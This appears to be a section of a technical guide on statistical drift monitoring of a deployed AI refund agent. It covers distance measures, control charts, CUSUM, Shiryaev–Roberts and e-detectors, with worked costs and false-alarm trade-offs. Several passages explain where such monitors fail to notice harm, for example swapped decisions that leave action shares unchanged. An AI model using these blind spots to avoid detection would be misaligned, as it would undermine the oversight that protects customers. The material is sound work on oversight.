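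The refund agent's table can hide a similar problem. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 daily claims come from customers the bank has identified as vulnerable. The agent normally escalates 40 of these claims to staff and closes one. After the update, it escalates only 20 and closes 21. If nothing changes for other customers, the overall table is identical to the one in the first section, with closures at 2%, but the agent is now wrongly closing a fifth of the claims from vulnerable customers.

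An average can also stay the same because two changes cancel out. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that one customer characteristic may move applicants towards a higher risk score while another moves them towards a lower one. An analyst who checks only the average risk would miss both changes.

Even checks on individual decisions can miss a difference between segments. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) gives the example of a lender whose agents deduct points when they are unsure about an applicant. People with short credit histories lose more points, so they are approved less often even when they are as creditworthy as everyone else. Applicants with the same final score get the same decision, so each decision passes a check for consistent treatment. The gap shows only when someone compares approval rates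 by segment.

Monitoring every segment separately can make a fault harder to find. If the 20 extra closures were spread evenly over 20 segments of 100 claims, each segment would go from one closure a day to two, which often happens by chance. The bank needs to monitor the overall count as well as a short list of segments where harm would be worst.

### Three measures for categories

Let pᵢ be the reference share of action i and qᵢ its current share. The population stability index (PSI) is

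PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ ÷ pᵢ),

where Σ means adding up over all categories and ln is the natural logarithm. Each category's contribution is its change in share multiplied by the logarithm of its relative change. For the refund agent, only two categories change. Closures contribute 0.01 × ln 2, or 0.0069, and escalations contribute −0.01 × ln(0.08 ÷ 0.09), or 0.0012. The total is 0.0081.

Lenders have long used the index to check whether current applicants resemble those whose data they used to build a scoring model. By custom, a value under 0.1 means no substantial change and one over 0.25 means a large change. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that such rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically. The rule is far too lax for the refund agent. If closures kept replacing escalations, the index would not pass 0.1 until closures reached about 5.3% of all cases. By then the fault would be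 costing the bank about 5,200 euros a day.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the reference from the current distribution is

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ).

KL divergence depends on the direction of comparison. For the refund agent, KL(p‖q) is 0.0037 and KL(q‖p) is 0.0044, and their sum is the stability index. The direction matters most when the agent starts doing something new. The new action has a reference share of zero, so it adds nothing directly to KL(p‖q) but makes KL(q‖p) infinite. Empty categories cause the same problem for the stability index. In a segment with 100 claims a day and a 1% closure rate, more than a third of days have no closures, and the bank cannot calculate the index for those days unless it first adds a small amount to every count (smoothing).

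The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with their average, m = (p + q) ÷ 2:

JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and always finite. With natural logarithms, it ranges from 0 nats for identical distributions to ln 2, or 0.693 nats, for distributions with no action in common. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) explains it using one action drawn from either of two distributions, chosen by a coin toss. The divergence is the average amount of information the action gives about which distribution it came from. For the refund agent, this is 0.0010 nats, so a single case gives almost no information about whether it came before or after the update. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) uses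 a measure from this family because it reacts strongly when one side uses a category heavily and the other never does. This helps detect new actions, but not a familiar action's rise from 1% to 2%.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, who work at Santander's AI Lab, turn the divergence into an indicator called M2:

M2 = 1 − JS ÷ ln 2.

A value of 1 means the observed decisions match the expected distribution exactly, and 0 means the two do not overlap. The researchers hold the expected distribution fixed during the comparison and smooth the observed counts. They advise firms that update the expected distribution to keep the old version for auditors. Each firm must set its own categories, time window and alarm limit. The researchers propose M2 as a candidate for testing and do not claim that Santander uses it.

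The table compares the harmful update with the travel card from the first section, assuming the extra document requests replace full refunds, which fall from 30% to 26%.

| Measure | Extra closures (harmful) | Travel card (harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.0081 | 0.0130 |
| KL(p‖q) | 0.0037 | 0.0065 |
| KL(q‖p) | 0.0044 | 0.0066 |
| JS, in nats | 0.0010 | 0.0016 |
| M2 | 0.9986 | 0.9977 |

The harmless change is larger by every measure. The formulas don't include the 60 euros that a wrong closure costs, so there is no reason to expect their values to reflect the harm. A dashboard that rounded M2 to two decimals would show 1.00 in both cases.

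A threshold copied from elsewhere can also be meaningless because the maximum Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence depends on the base of the logarithm. *Qualixar OS* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which describes a software platform for running agents, gives a JS threshold of 0.877. In nats, the maximum is 0.693, so no change could reach that threshold. With base-two logarithms, the maximum is 1, and only a change that left almost no overlap between the two distributions would exceed the threshold.

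### How much of the distance is chance

Even if the agent doesn't change, one day's shares never match the reference exactly, so the measured distance is always a little above zero. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, worked out how large it should be. When nothing has changed, JS approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, the standard distribution for sums of squared random deviations, scaled down by the sample sizes. With a fixed reference, B categories and n cases, its mean is

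(B − 1) ÷ (8 × n).

For six categories and 400 cases, the mean divergence from chance alone is 5 ÷ 3,200, or about 0.0016 nats. The refund agent's true divergence of 0.0010 is smaller, so a sample of 400 cases gives little sign of a change. For a full day of 2,000 cases, the mean falls to 0.0003. Chance alone would push the daily figure above about 0.0007 on one day in 20, and the update pushes it above that level on most days. A limit based on sampling noise would therefore probably catch the fault quickly, while the customary limit would never catch it. The next section covers how many false alarms such a limit causes when the bank applies it every day.

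This works only if the reference is large. If the bank compared today only with yesterday, both days would contribute noise and the mean would double. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but real claims come in batches, for example when one merchant fails to deliver to hundreds of customers. The bank should therefore check the calculated noise against data from its own past days.

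Small categories are also a problem. Karasan and Hekimoğlu advise using the formula only if every category has at least five expected cases, and a category that makes up 1% of 400 cases has only four. One of their remedies is to merge categories, but merging the two smallest would hide the change at the refund bank. Those categories, escalations and closures, together make up 10% of cases both before and after the update, so merging them would reduce every measure in the table to exactly zero. Simulation is safer. As du Pisanie and colleagues describe, an analyst can draw thousands of random samples from the reference distribution, calculate the measure for each and see how large it gets by chance.

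The bank's choice among the three measures matters much less than how it sets the limit. For small changes, the measures are nearly multiples of each other, with the stability index about eight times JS. In Karasan and Hekimoğlu's simulations with two samples of 200, JS detected a change 27% of the time and the other two detected it 32% of the time. But the other two had false alarm rates of 6.1% and 7.1%, compared with 4.3% for JS, so part of their advantage comes from a limit that is easier to exceed.

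With very large samples, almost any difference eventually becomes statistically significant. An insurer whose agents make a million decisions a day would get alarms for shifts too small to matter, so it needs to set a minimum size of change for an alarm as well as a threshold for statistical significance.

### Amounts and text

Amounts need a different measure, because sorting them into bands discards changes within a band. If the agent cut every partial refund by 10 euros and the bank used bands of 50 euros, most refunds would stay in the same band. The Wasserstein distance avoids this. For two distributions of amounts, it is

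W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx,

where F(x) and G(x) are the shares of reference and current payments that are no larger than x. With equal numbers of payments, it is the same as sorting both lists and averaging the differences between the first pair, the second pair and so on. The result is in euros. In this example, W is 10 euros, and over 300 partial refunds a day, customers lose 3,000 euros.

Averaging can also hide rare large errors. If the agent overpaid one of the 300 customers by 300 euros, W would be only 1 euro, probably less than the ordinary daily variation. Catching such errors requires a limit on payment amounts or a separate count of large payments. MI9 uses the Mann–Whitney test for continuous quantities such as response times. This test is even less sensitive to rare extremes because it compares the ranks of values in two samples, and the largest payment keeps the same rank however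 large it gets.

For the agent's letters, the bank can first convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares two collections of texts:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

Here x and x′ are letters from the reference period, y and y′ are current letters, and k measures how similar two embeddings are. If both collections come from the same distribution, letters are as similar across the two periods as within them, and the result is close to zero.

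MMD can detect changes that no one defined a category for, such as a colder tone or a new reason for declining claims, but a redesigned template would trigger it just as easily. It also inherits the faults of the embedding, which may place "we will refund you" close to "we will not refund you". MMD is very poor at detecting rare changes. If 1% of letters change completely, MMD² is only one ten-thousandth of its value if all of them changed.

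### A separate count for rare harmful actions

The refund bank already knows that wrongly closing a case does harm, so it can count closures directly. The daily count normally has a standard deviation of about 4.4, so a rise from 20 to 40 is about 4.5 standard deviations. On a full day with six categories, JS would show the change about as clearly. The direct count works better when the bank adds detail. If the bank split each of the six actions by ten customer segments, making 60 categories, the average noise in JS would rise from 0.0003 to 0.0037 nats. A fault spread evenly across the segments would still add only 0.0010 nats to JS, but it would be as clear in the closure count as before.

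A monitor can also treat a rise in a count differently from a fall. Boston and colleagues flag only unusually low values for measures of quality and only unusually high values for resource use. The bank would similarly investigate a rise in closures immediately and a fall later. Multiplying the excess closures by 60 euros also gives an estimate of the daily cost, which no distance measure provides.

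A count of prohibited actions can catch a harmful action only if somebody thought of it beforehand. A distance over all categories can reveal a change that nobody expected, and sometimes does so earlier. In a simulation that de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues built so that harmless actions shifted first, M2 raised the alarm before a count of prohibited actions did. The refund bank should therefore keep both measures, with a separate limit for each rare action it knows to be harmful.

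### Harm that leaves the shares unchanged

Suppose an update makes the agent decline 100 valid claims a day that it used to refund, and refund 100 invalid ones that it used to decline. The agent now makes 200 more wrong decisions a day, ten times as many as in the original example. Yet it still refunds 30% of claims in full and declines 25%, so PSI, KL and JS are all zero, M2 is 1, and separate counts of refunds and declines stay the same. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that M2 can miss harms that don't change the shares it monitors.

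More detailed records sometimes help. If the invalid claims come mostly from one merchant, for example, the shares for that merchant will change. The bank can also track how quantities relate. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) measures the change in correlations between all pairs of numeric variables. If the agent started paying the right set of amounts to the wrong customers, the distribution of payments would stay the same, but the correlation between the amount claimed and the amount paid would fall.

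The most direct method is to give the agent the same cases again. *RADE* (2026) defines drift between two versions as the probability that they choose different outcomes for the same request, estimated on a fixed set of test requests. For the swapped refunds, this is 200 out of 2,000, or 10%. For the extra closures, it is 1%, or 20 changed cases, which staff could read in an afternoon. Since suppliers may update without notice, the bank would have to run the test regularly and keep the earlier outcomes. It would also have to connect the agent to copies of the bank's systems so that the agent doesn't pay old refunds again during the test.

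Some outcomes will differ even when nothing has changed, because language models' output is partly random. *AgentMark* (2026) ran the same agents three times on the same tasks and compared the distributions of their choices. The average JS divergence was 0.07 to 0.08 at the first step. Over whole tasks, it reached 0.18 for agents using software tools and 0.46 in a simulated household, where early differences led to different situations later. These figures compare runs of individual tasks, so they can't be compared with the bank's 0.0010 for a whole day. But because runs of the same agent can differ, the bank should first run the unchanged agent twice to learn how many outcomes differ by chance.

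Replaying cases will not reveal when a decision gets worse but stays in the same category, such as a partial refund that is too small or a decline with a false reason. *RADE* therefore compares outcomes and also checks whether each answer is correct. For refunds, someone who knows the right answer has to look at the amount and read the letter.

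## Detection delay and false alarms in theory

Suppose the refund bank tests each day's action distribution against a limit that 5% of normal days exceed by chance. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, and over a year the bank can expect about 18 false alarms. A stricter limit delays the first false alarm but doesn't prevent it. With a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each day, the bank would still get one every 1,000 days on average.

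Even if the bank pooled all the cases since launch and repeated the same 5% test on them every evening, the chance of at least one false alarm would reach about 19% by the tenth evening and keep rising towards certainty. In *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) compare this to p-hacking, where a researcher repeats an analysis until something looks significant.

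A monitor that runs for years needs a different measure of error, usually the average run length, which is the mean number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The refund agent handles 730,000 cases a year, so one false alarm a year means an average run length of 730,000 cases. The bank wants a long average run length and a short detection delay, but raising the alarm limit lengthens both.

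### Shewhart's control chart

Walter Shewhart devised the control chart in the 1920s. An inspector plots one number per period and investigates when it falls outside fixed limits, usually three standard deviations from the mean. The refund agent normally closes 20 cases a day without a decision, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. The upper limit is therefore just over 33, and 34 or more closures trigger an alarm. Chance alone produces a count that high about once every 390 days.

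The chart works well for the supplier's update. With 40 closures expected a day, the count reaches 34 on about 85% of days. The average delay is 1.2 days, during which the agent wrongly closes 24 extra cases.

The chart does much worse when the closure rate rises only from 1% to 1.1%, or from 20 to 22 closures a day. The count then reaches 34 about once every 98 days, and the agent wrongly closes almost 200 extra cases in that time. The chart is slow because it uses only one day's count at a time. Twenty days in a row with 25 closures each would never trigger it, although their total of 500 is five standard deviations above the normal 400.

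### From the likelihood ratio to the CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page published a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It carries evidence over from one case to the next. The derivation starts with a single case and asks how much more probable the agent's action is if the closure rate has risen to 2% than if it is still 1%:

L = probability of the action at the new rate ÷ probability at the old rate.

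For a closure, this likelihood ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.01, or 2. For any other action it is 0.98 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.99. The logarithm of L, written z, is +0.693 for a closure and −0.0102 for anything else.

If the cases are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply and the logarithms add up. The evidence that the rate changed at case k, judged after case n, is therefore the sum of z from case k to case n. The bank doesn't know k, so it uses the starting point that gives the largest sum. It does not have to recalculate every sum to find it. Once a running total drops below zero, the cases in it count against a change, and any later starting point does better without them. The bank can discard them and start again from zero:

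Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + zₙ).

The alarm comes when W reaches a limit h.

In this CUSUM, one closure raises the total by about as much as 68 other cases lower it. Normally one case in 100 ends in closure, so the total keeps falling back to zero. After the update, one in 50 does, and the total climbs. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes the same pattern in general terms, with the accumulated log-likelihood drifting downwards before a change and upwards after it. For the refund agent, the average movement is −0.0031 per case before the update and +0.0039 after it.

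The second figure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new closure rate from the old one, in nats. It measures how much information each case gives about the change. If the bank also scored escalations, which fall from 9% to 8%, it would rise to 0.0044 nats, the value calculated earlier for all six actions.

### Lorden's result

Page's method worked, but it was unclear how close it came to the best possible performance. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, supplied the theory to answer this. He measured delay in the worst case, when the change comes at the worst moment and after the least helpful data. For a CUSUM, the worst case is a change that comes when the running total is zero.

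His results give two simple rules:

average run length ≥ eʰ,

detection delay ≈ h ÷ I,

where I is the information per case. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) cites a matching lower bound, which the CUSUM achieves. When run lengths are very long, no procedure can have a worst-case delay much shorter than the logarithm of its average run length divided by I. Later proofs went further. By Lorden's criterion, the CUSUM is the best monitor for any chosen run length, according to *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015).

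For one false alarm a year, the refund bank needs eʰ = 730,000, so h is 13.5. The delay is 13.5 ÷ 0.0039, or about 3,450 cases. This takes 1.7 days and results in about 35 extra wrong closures, which cost 2,070 euros.

A hand calculation gives the same answer. After the update, 50 cases contain on average one closure, which adds 0.693 to the total, and 49 other actions, which subtract 0.497. Every 50 cases therefore raise the total by 0.196, so reaching 13.5 takes 69 sets of 50, or 3,450 cases. The agent closes 69 cases in that time, about half of which it would have closed without the update.

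Because h grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, making them much rarer raises the limit only slightly. Going from one false alarm a year to one every ten years adds 2.3 to h. For a fault of this size, that lengthens the delay by about 590 cases, which harms six more customers and costs the bank 350 euros. The trade-off is much worse for a small drift, because the extra 2.3 takes far longer to accumulate.

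### Why smaller drifts do more harm

If the closure rate rises only to 1.1%, each case provides 0.000049 nats of information, an eightieth of what it provides when the rate doubles. Lorden's rule gives a delay of about 276,000 cases, or 138 days. During that time the agent makes two extra wrong closures a day, 276 in all, which cost about 16,600 euros. This is eight times the damage done before the alarm when the rate doubles, although the daily harm is a tenth as large.

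For a small rise d in a rate p, the information is approximately

I ≈ d² ÷ (2 × p × (1 − p)).

The delay h ÷ I therefore grows with the square of 1 ÷ d. The number of extra wrong actions before the alarm is the delay multiplied by d:

extra wrong actions ≈ 2 × p × (1 − p) × h ÷ d.

When the rise is half as large, the delay is four times as long and about twice as many customers suffer. The table uses the exact information and a limit of 13.5.

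| Closure rate after the change | Delay in cases | Delay in days | Extra wrong closures | Cost in euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,030 | 0.5 | 21 | 1,230 |
| 2% | 3,450 | 1.7 | 35 | 2,070 |
| 1.5% | 12,300 | 6.2 | 62 | 3,700 |
| 1.1% | 276,000 | 138 | 276 | 16,600 |

The number of cases a day does not appear in the formula. A bank with 20,000 claims a day loses money ten times as fast from the same fault but also collects evidence ten times as fast. If it allowed one false alarm a year, it would detect the doubling in about five hours, after 40 extra wrong closures.

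But the delay depends on the normal rate p. Suppose the bank counted closures together with escalations, bringing the category's normal share to 10%, and that share rose by the same one percentage point. The delay would be 12.5 days instead of 1.7, with 250 extra wrong closures instead of 35. This is another reason to count rare harmful actions separately.

### How cautious the limit is

In these figures, the CUSUM is slower than Shewhart's chart for both the large and the small rise, but the two monitors don't have the same false alarm rate. Lorden's eʰ is only a lower bound on the average run length, which can be much longer. With a limit of 13.5, a CUSUM tuned to a doubling would give the refund bank a false alarm about once in 400 years. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) warn in *E-detectors* that a limit set from the guarantee alone may be very conservative for a CUSUM.

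The gap is wide here because each case provides so little information. Lorden's delay rule is accurate when h is large compared with the logarithm of 1 ÷ I, which is 5.5 for the refund agent. A standard approximation for the true run length gives a limit of about 7.5 for one false alarm a year. With that limit, the CUSUM detects the doubling after 0.9 days and 17 extra closures. For the rise to 1.1%, a CUSUM tuned to that size needs a limit of about 3.6 and takes 28 days, with 55 extra closures. The bank can expect the 35 and 276 closures if it relies on the simple guarantee, and these are upper figures for a well-calibrated monitor.

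With the calibrated limits, smaller drifts still do more harm, but the harm rises less steeply as drifts shrink, and eventually it starts to fall. A monitor that gives one false alarm a year also raises an alarm about once a year when the agent has barely changed, so harm from a very small drift can build up for only about that long. Staff would then have to find the fault in cases that look almost normal.

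### The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure

A CUSUM keeps only the likeliest starting point for the change. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the evidence for every possible starting point:

Rₙ = Lₙ × (1 + Rₙ₋₁), starting from R₀ = 0.

If nothing has changed, L averages 1, because 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98 ÷ 0.99) = 1. R therefore grows by an average of 1 per case, so it takes an average of at least A cases to reach a limit A. A limit of 730,000 guarantees an average run length of at least a year, and the true average is only slightly longer than that.

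Karunamuni and Zhang, in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, describe a related Bayesian procedure, Shiryaev's solution for a change that has a fixed chance of starting at each observation. It stops once the probability that the change has already happened passes a set level. The bank has no good estimate of how often its supplier will break the agent, but the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which results when the assumed chance shrinks towards zero, does not need one.

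This table compares the monitors. Except for the daily count, each is tuned to the rise that actually occurs.

| Monitor | Average time between false alarms | Rise to 2%: delay, extra closures | Rise to 1.1%: delay, extra closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily count, alarm at 34 | 390 days | 1.2 days, 24 | 98 days, 197 |
| CUSUM, h = 13.5 | At least a year, in fact centuries | 1.7 days, 35 | 138 days, 276 |
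| CUSUM, calibrated limit | A year | 0.9 days, 17 | 28 days, 55 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts, A = 730,000 | At least a year | About 1 day, 19 | About 32 days, 64 |

For a doubling, the choice of monitor matters little. The daily count is easy to explain to a manager and leads to only a few more closures than the best monitor. For the small rise, accumulating evidence cuts the harm to less than a third. Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts form when a firm has no reliable way to calibrate a CUSUM, because with the same guaranteed limit, Shiryaev–Roberts always raises the alarm at least as early as the CUSUM.

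### E-processes and Ville's inequality

All these calculations require the exact probability of each action before the change. An e-process, which requires less information, measures the evidence against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. It is never negative, and if the hypothesis is true, it averages at most 1 no matter when the bank decides to stop and check it.

Gauthier and colleagues explain it as a bet. A gambler starts with one euro and repeatedly bets that the agent has changed, at odds that are fair if it hasn't. For the refund agent, each closure doubles the gambler's money and any other action reduces it by about 1%. Nobody can expect to profit from fair bets, so a large fortune is evidence that the agent has changed.

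Under Ville's inequality, the chance that the fortune ever reaches 1 ÷ α is at most α if nothing has changed. To see why, suppose a gambler stops on reaching 20 euros and gets there with probability P. The gambler's average fortune is then at least 20 × P. That average cannot exceed 1 euro, so P is at most 5%. The bound covers all checks together, so the bank can check after every case without raising the chance of a false alarm above α.

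But a single e-process that starts at launch is poor at detecting later changes. While the agent works as approved, the gambler keeps losing, and the logarithm of the fortune falls by about 6.2 a day, or 187 in 30 days. If the supplier's update comes after those 30 days, the gambler needs 24 more days just to get back to one euro.

Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new e-process at every case and combining them into an "e-detector". Taking the largest e-process gives a generalised CUSUM, and adding them up gives a generalised Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. With a limit of 1 ÷ α, the average run length is at least 1 ÷ α. The proof uses the argument already given for Shiryaev–Roberts, that the combined total grows by at most 1 per case on average if nothing has changed.

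The extra generality lets a firm describe normal behaviour loosely. Shin and colleagues demonstrate this with the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed only that the team's average margin had been no better than −1 point and that no game would end with a margin above 80, without modelling its scores. They set the average run length to at least 1,000 games and looked for a rise in the average margin above +1. The alarm came in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. The refund bank could similarly assume that the chance of a closure is at most 1%, whatever the agent does with its other cases. Detection is slower when the true rate is well below the assumed maximum, because the gambler then starts each recovery from bets at unfavourable odds.

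### A false alarm ever, or only how often

Ville's inequality limits the chance that a false alarm ever happens, while the average run length limits how often false alarms happen in the long run. These guarantees are very different for an agent that works without an end date. With an average run length of a year, the chance of a false alarm is about 8% in the first 30 days, and a false alarm within ten years is practically certain.

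An e-detector can also meet the stricter guarantee, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Shin and colleagues note that the e-processes must then start with smaller stakes that add up to no more than one euro. One suitable choice is a stake of 1 ÷ (k × (k + 1)) euros for the process that starts at case k. The detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so it has no upper limit. With a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the rough formula gives a delay of 2.3 days for a doubling that begins after one day of operation. If the doubling begins after a year, the delay is 3.8 days, with 77 extra closures in that time, and after ten years it is 4.4 days.

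The looser guarantee is usually more useful for a monitor of the whole agent. A bank can plan its staffing around one false alarm a year, and it will retest and replace the agent several times in ten years anyway.

The stricter guarantee suits tasks that end. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) monitors single tasks in which another model scores each of the agent's steps. It limits the chance that the monitor ever stops a task that would have succeeded. It sets the alarm limit using the highest value the evidence reached in each earlier successful task, and it needs at least 59 such tasks to hold the error to 5% with 95% confidence. Because the 5% applies to each task separately, the refund agent's monitor could still interrupt up to 100 sound cases a day.

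### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale does not need a stated reference distribution. A martingale is a gambler's running wealth in a fair game, and this one tests whether the order of the cases matters. If nothing has changed, the newest case is equally likely to hold any rank when all cases so far are ordered by how unusual they are.

Suppose the agent has handled 60,000 cases, 600 of them closures, and the bank ranks closures as the most unusual action. A new closure is placed at random within the top 1%. In normal times, 1% of new cases land there. After the update, 2% do, and a gambler who bets on the top 1% makes money. Shin and colleagues show that restarting such bets at every case yields an e-detector with the usual guarantee on the average run length.

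The method assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order was equally likely before the change. A weekly pattern violates this assumption. As with any reference that updates itself, faulty cases also enter the ranking over time and begin to look normal, although with 60,000 earlier cases this matters only for a slow drift. The bank also normally has to decide beforehand what counts as unusual, and if it ranked cases by the amount claimed, it would learn nothing about closures.

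### When the reference is an estimate

The refund bank's 1% is estimated from 30 days of cases, with a standard error of about 0.04 percentage points, so the true rate when the agent works as approved could easily be 1.08%. A CUSUM tuned to a doubling would be little affected, because its total climbs only when the rate is above 1.44%. A CUSUM tuned to 1.1% climbs at any rate above 1.05%. At a true rate of 1.08% and with a limit of 13.5, it would raise a false alarm after about 228 days, and the guarantee based on an exact 1% would not hold.

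One response is to use a less favourable reference. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* designs a CUSUM for the pair of distributions, before and after the change, that are hardest to tell apart within the stated uncertainty. If the bank allows for a normal rate of up to 1.08% and still looks for 2%, the delay at the same limit rises from 1.7 to 2.1 days. The added delay is small, but a rise to 1.1% would be much harder to detect because it is barely above 1.08%. To detect so small a rise, the bank needs a longer reference period. With about six months of cases, 1.05% would be three standard errors above the estimate.

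Gordon and Pollak (1997), in *Average Run Length to False Alarm for Surveillance Schemes*, avoid estimating the unknown quantity in problems with a suitable symmetry. A monitor of refund amounts could, for example, use ratios between payments, which don't depend on their general level. Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, fixes the delay for a given change, rather than the run length to false alarm, and looks for the monitor with the fewest false alarms across the possible references. This might suit a bank, which may know how many harmed customers it would tolerate but not what run length to choose.

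Resampling is the most practical solution. The bank draws thousands of artificial years from its reference data, runs the monitor on each, and adjusts the limit until the average run length matches the target. To account for uncertainty in the reference data, it also has to redraw the reference month each time. Otherwise, the artificial years are all drawn as if the 1% estimate were exact.

In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) replace the unknown average in an e-detector with the average of a calibration set from before the change. They prove that the run length reaches its target as the set grows, provided that the set is independent of the monitored cases and is not used to choose the bets. In their experiments with text and images, 30 observations were enough. That is too few for rare actions, because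 a set of 30 refund cases has a 74% chance of containing no closures.

### When one action depends on another

Most of the formulas assume that cases are independent, but batches of claims about one merchant are not. If the normal 20 closures a day came in batches of five, the average would stay the same but the standard deviation would rise from 4.4 to 10. Shewhart's chart would then give a false alarm on one day in nine instead of one in 390. Three batches within 200 cases could push a CUSUM to its calibrated limit of 7.5.

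*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that dependence is normal for these systems, because earlier answers, tool results and users' reactions shape later ones. Xie proposes monitoring the distribution of each result given what came before it. For the refund agent, the probability of a closure would depend on the merchant and on how the agent ended that merchant's recent claims. The fifth closure in a batch would then add little to the total, because it was already likely after the previous four.

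E-processes tolerate dependence between cases if each bet is fair given the past. Here, the probability that the agent closes a case must be at most 1% for every case, whatever happened just before it. This condition fails within a batch, so an e-process that assumes a fixed 1% fails along with the CUSUM. The bank needs either a model of how the probability depends on earlier cases or a larger unit of analysis. It could treat each batch as one observation, or resample whole days when calibrating, which preserves the dependence within each day.

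### When the mix of cases changes

The failed airline from the earlier example would cause a false alarm in a CUSUM too. Suppose the agent normally closes 3% of flight claims and 0.78% of all others. If flight claims rise from a tenth to a third of the total, the overall closure rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, and a CUSUM tuned to detect a doubling of the rate would reach 13.5 after about 13 days.

The conditional approach also helps here, because the bank can calculate each likelihood ratio from the rate for that type of claim. A closed flight claim, for example, counts as 6% against 3%. If the agent has not changed, the ratio then averages 1 for every type, and the guarantee holds for any mix of claim types. But the bank must estimate more rates, each from fewer cases, and it has no rate for a type of claim that did not exist in the reference period. If the rates within types also vary with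 the season, the false alarms return.

### When the size of the change is unknown

The supplier's update doubled the closure rate, but the bank could not have known that beforehand. A CUSUM tuned to a doubling, with a limit of 13.5, would take more than 20 years to detect a rise to 1.1%, because its total falls on average at any rate below 1.44%. A CUSUM tuned to 1.1% detects a doubling after 7.4 days and 147 extra closures, compared with 1.7 days and 35 extra closures for the one tuned to a doubling.

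A mixture covers increases of several sizes at once. The bank runs an e-detector for each of, say, five possible rates and averages their values. Shin and colleagues show that the average is itself an e-detector, so the guarantee on the run length still holds. At worst, only one of the five is growing and the average is a fifth of that detector's value, which has the same effect as raising h by ln 5, or 1.6. For most banks, the wider coverage is worth the longer delay, which by the rough formula goes from 1.7 to 1.9 days for a doubling and from 138 to 154 days for a rise to 1.1%.

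The alternative is to adjust the bet as data come in. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the odds stay fair if each bet uses only earlier observations. Zhou and colleagues apply this principle to learning what has changed. At every step, their monitor looks for a feature that distinguishes recent texts from older ones and bets that the next text will have it. This learning takes observations, so a fixed monitor will usually raise an alarm sooner if the bank correctly anticipated the change.

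Gauthier and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the average time to detection when the size of the deviation is unknown. They have to assume a smallest deviation worth finding, because a test may never reliably detect arbitrarily small ones. For the doubling of closures with a limit of 730,000, their bound is about 2.4 million cases, or more than three years. A well-chosen bet of their kind gains evidence almost exactly as fast as the likelihood ratio and would need about 3,450 cases. The bound is so loose because it has to hold for any bounded quantity, including ones far noisier than a rare closure. It proves that the alarm will come, but the bank can't use it to estimate how many customers it will have to compensate.

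## Telling harmful change from harmless change

A CUSUM on closures can raise an alarm within a day of the supplier's update, but the alarm doesn't show whether any customer is worse off. To find out, the refund bank needs to know whether each decision was right and, if it was wrong, what it cost. In most cases the bank will never learn this without checking, and in the rest it may take weeks. The bank therefore has to estimate the harm or pay staff to look for it.

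### Drift without harm and harm without drift

Suppose parcels go missing every Christmas and customers claim for them in January. For six weeks, the refund agent handles 3,000 claims a day instead of 2,000 and decides all of them correctly. It refunds 600 of the 1,000 extra claims in full, so the share of full refunds rises from 30% to 40%. If the other shares fall in proportion, the PSI is about 0.044, more than five times its value after the harmful update. The bank also pays twice as many full refunds as usual, but customers would be worse off if a manager switched the agent off.

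Lending offers a costlier example of harm without drift than the swapped refunds described earlier. Suppose a lender has fixed the number of applications its agent approves at 600 out of 1,000 a day. After a software change, the agent reads annual bonuses as monthly income. It now approves 50 applicants a day whom it should decline, in place of 50 creditworthy ones, so the approval rate stays at 60%. If the wrongly approved borrowers default 20% of the time instead of 3%, and each default costs 4,000 euros, the lender adds 34,000 euros of expected losses every day.

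In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) use simulated data to show how poorly general drift tests separate harmful change from harmless change. They ran conformal test martingales on two slow drifts in the share of cases belonging to one class. The model's error rate stayed acceptable when the share rose from 10% to 45%, but became much worse when it rose from 50% to 85%. The martingales behaved much the same in both, even though they ranked cases by how far the model's prediction was from the true answer.

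### Testing whether losses have risen

Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test the loss itself. They need a label for each monitored case, meaning the correct answer, and a loss that measures how bad the model's answer was. The average expected loss is the risk. Their null hypothesis is that, at every time since monitoring began,

average risk so far ≤ reference risk + ε,

where ε is the rise that the firm is willing to tolerate. A drift that keeps the risk within this limit counts as harmless, however large it is.

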